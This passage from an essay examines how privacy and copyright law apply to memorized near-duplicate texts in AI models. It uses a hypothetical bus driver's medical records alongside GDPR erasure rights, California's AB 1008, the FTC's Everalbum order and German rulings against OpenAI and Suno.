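Even a rare disclosure may not be insignificant. If the model gives the diagnosis in one answer out of 1,000, someone who asks 1,000 times has a 63 percent chance of seeing it, though they would still have to tell it apart from the wrong answers. An average over everyone in the training data could hide this risk, because most people's records may have no near-copies.

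The condition also applies to people rather than to individual records. If the developer retrains without A but keeps B and C, the new model is still trained on Tarrant's data. If it readily outputs her diagnosis, it is not anonymous, even though it was never trained on A.

The EDPB considers that the GDPR doesn't apply to running a model if the developer shows that this involves no personal data, even if the model was trained unlawfully. Otherwise, regulators can respond to unlawful training with a fine or an order to erase part of the dataset. If partial erasure isn't possible, they can order the developer to erase the whole dataset, the model or both, provided that is proportionate.

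The EDPB also suggests that developers let people report that a model has regurgitated their data and explain how to reproduce it. Tarrant could then complain about an answer without knowing which sentence caused it. But the EDPB presents this kind of reporting, deduplication, and methods that suppress data after training as extra safeguards. It does not specify how similar a copy must be for an erasure to have to include it.

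### California and orders to delete a model

California's privacy law also gives people a right to have businesses delete their personal information. A 2024 amendment, AB 1008, in effect since January 2025, clarifies that this information can exist in AI systems "capable of outputting personal information". A developer in California therefore can't easily argue that Tarrant's diagnosis stopped being personal information when training turned it into parameters.

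Although AB 1008 extends California's deletion right to the model, the right is narrower than Article 17 in other ways. It covers only information that a business collected from the person making the request, and the developer got A from her employer. She would probably have to start with the employer, which must pass a deletion request on to companies to which it sold or shared the data, with some exceptions. California's definition of personal information also excludes publicly available information and lawfully obtained, truthful information on a matter of public concern, so the newspaper's C may well fall outside it.

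The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has used a much blunter remedy. In a 2021 case, it alleged that Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app called Ever, had misled users about face recognition and had kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, after promising to delete them. The settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos, face data it had derived without consent, and the face recognition models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos or videos.

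Deleting a model removes what it learned from every member of a cluster, including copies nobody has found. But the next model can learn the same content if those copies stay in the data. The FTC's remedy was also a response to a company's conduct towards its users, and Tarrant couldn't demand it as an individual.

In *Forget Me Not?* (2026), Hutson, Whitney and Conrad argue that regulators should match the remedy to the harm, using targeted unlearning in some cases and deleting the whole model in others. Near-copies make that choice harder because a targeted remedy costs less but may achieve little if the regulator names only one record.

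### Wording and facts in copyright

Copyright protects the way an author expresses something, not the underlying facts or ideas. A novelist can object to copies of a passage but not to a loose summary of what happens in it. Copyright can still cover some paraphrases as well as near-duplicates. Authors generally control translations of their work, even though a German translation of an English passage shares almost no words with it. A close paraphrase that follows a passage's distinctive details in order may also infringe.

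In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court applied copyright to text inside a model. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songwriters. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA complained that OpenAI's models had memorized the lyrics and repeated large parts of them verbatim in response to simple questions. The court largely agreed with GEMA but rejected a separate claim that OpenAI had violated the songwriters' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them.

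*Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) reports that the court found song lyrics were copied both when the model memorized them and when it output them to users. The court held that an exception for text and data mining covered the copying needed to assemble the training data, but not the training of the model. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports that the court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany. It did not matter to the court that the model stored the lyrics as probability values.

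On this reasoning, a developer might lawfully hold a copy of a song in a dataset and still infringe by training a model that can reproduce it. Deleting the lyrics page would not be enough if the model could still reproduce the song from other sources. This is a realistic problem because Jha and colleagues found that a song's words can be scattered across many unrelated documents. A songwriter's claim would cover near-duplicates and long quotations, which do the most to keep a song reproducible, but not a review that only describes what the song is about.

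The judgment came from a court of first instance and was open to appeal. The same court has since taken a similar view of recorded music. In July 2026, Rath's *Klage der Gema* (2026) reported that the court had ruled that Suno, whose AI generates songs, must pay damages. The court compared a model to a compressed image or music file, which loses some detail but is still a copy. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) points out that this contradicts a British ruling in Getty Images' case against Stability AI. A developer may therefore have to remove memorized text in one country but not in another.

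### The five records compared

A privacy request from Tarrant and a copyright claim from whoever wrote A would cover different texts. The table also includes Gordon Pell's record, which follows A's template but is about another driver. The GDPR entries assume that the developer has no special exception for using the health data.

| Text | Source | Tarrant's erasure request under the GDPR | Copyright claim over A |
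|---|---|---|---|
| A | her employer's case note | covers it | weak, because A is a plain statement of facts |
| A′ | the same note, lightly edited | covers it | weak, for the same reason |
| B | the developer's synthetic rewording | covers it | does not cover it |
| C | a newspaper's lawful report | disputed | does not cover it |
| Pell's record | another case note | does not cover it | as weak as for A′ |

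The copyright column would matter if the text were more creative. In *Infopaq* (2009), the EU's Court of Justice held that copying as few as eleven words can count as reproduction if they express the author's own intellectual creation. A′ shares exactly eleven consecutive words with A, but those words are only a plain statement that a bus driver in Norwick stopped driving in March 2023. If they were instead a memorable sentence by a novelist, a near-copy like A′ could infringe, while texts like B and C would not.

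B is the easiest paraphrase to decide because the developer produced it from Tarrant's record and deleting it wouldn't restrict any other person's speech. Using a model to write the sentence doesn't give the developer a better claim to keep it. If the rewording had changed epilepsy to diabetes, B would still be personal data about Tarrant, and she could also demand a correction.

C is harder because the newspaper had a right to publish it. But the developer is using the report for a different purpose and needs its own legal basis. The Court of Justice drew a similar distinction in its 2014 *Google Spain* ruling, which concerned old newspaper notices about a man's debts. It held that a search engine may have to remove links to such notices from the results for a person's name even when the newspaper can lawfully keep them online.

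### Should the whole cluster go?

The argument for deleting all four sentences about Tarrant is that her employers, neighbours and insurers can learn her diagnosis from the model whichever sentence the model learned it from. In the DUSK experiment, leaving out one of five documents hardly changed a model's score on the facts they shared. If deleting only A changes the model's answer that little, it barely protects her, even if the developer can prove that A was removed.

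Deleting only the listed record would also reward copying. A developer could generate fifty rewordings of every personal record before training, then delete the originals on request and lose very little. This argument seems decisive for A, A′ and B, since the developer holds all three and they come from the same record.

The main objection to deleting C concerns other people's speech. If Tarrant had caused a crash after hiding her illness, readers would have a strong interest in the newspaper's report, and a model that could discuss everything in the story except the cause would be less useful to them. Article 17 makes an exception for data use that is necessary for freedom of expression and information, but training on a report isn't the same as publishing one, and the report stays online whatever the developer does. The objection grows stronger as more people get their news from AI models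 instead of newspapers.

Accuracy can be a reason to delete copies or to keep them. Suppose that in 2025 the newspaper reported that Tarrant's doctors had revised the diagnosis. If the developer deletes that report along with the rest of the cluster but misses an old paraphrase, the model will retain only the outdated diagnosis. A wide search also finds texts about other people, because many close embedding matches aren't real duplicates. Deleting every match without checking could erase Pell's record and others like it.

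Article 17 has no general exception for expensive erasure, although a controller may refuse manifestly unfounded or excessive requests. The limits based on cost and effort apply to the separate duty to tell other organisations about an erasure. The EDPB lists feasibility among the factors a regulator considers when choosing a penalty or an order, along with the risk to the people affected and the seriousness of the breach. A regulator could therefore reasonably require a developer to search its fine-tuning data thoroughly without making it retrain a large model for every missed paraphrase.

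The sensible default is to delete the requester's record, its near-duplicates and everything derived from it, and to judge independent reports one at a time. The case for removing C from the training data is fairly strong because Tarrant is a private person with a medical condition. It would be much weaker for a minister who had concealed an illness while in office.

### Removing data or blocking answers

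In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Cooper and colleagues argue that policymakers should not treat removal and output suppression as interchangeable. A model trained without certain examples may still produce the information they contained, and suppressing an answer doesn't remove anything from the model. A developer who achieves only one of these doesn't satisfy a law that requires the other.

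Near-copies support the first half of this argument, and the Munich ruling supports the second. If a memorized song is an unlawful copy, a filter that stops the model from outputting it doesn't end the infringement. The EDPB similarly notes that measures affecting outputs may reduce the chance of obtaining data by questioning the model without reducing the risk of direct extraction.

Hutson and colleagues accept the distinction but are more hopeful about unlearning, which they see as a partial remedy that regulators can combine with others. For legally significant requests, they recommend heavier methods, such as exact deletion, which leave a record that an auditor can check. They would use filters for everyday safety. They also warn that a model may keep traces of a person even when it matches one trained without that person's data, which they consider contrary to the purpose of privacy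 law.

Such a model has unlearned correctly under Yoon and colleagues' definition. But Article 17 gives Tarrant a right over information about her, not over one example's influence, so a developer can satisfy that definition and still be required to erase B.

Combining the remedies works reasonably well for her cluster. The developer can retrain without A, A′ and B, and if it has good grounds to keep C, it can filter out answers that connect her name with her health. People could still ask the model about staff shortages on Norwick's buses. But a developer that releases the parameters for anyone to download can't rely on a filter, and would also need to remove C from the training data.
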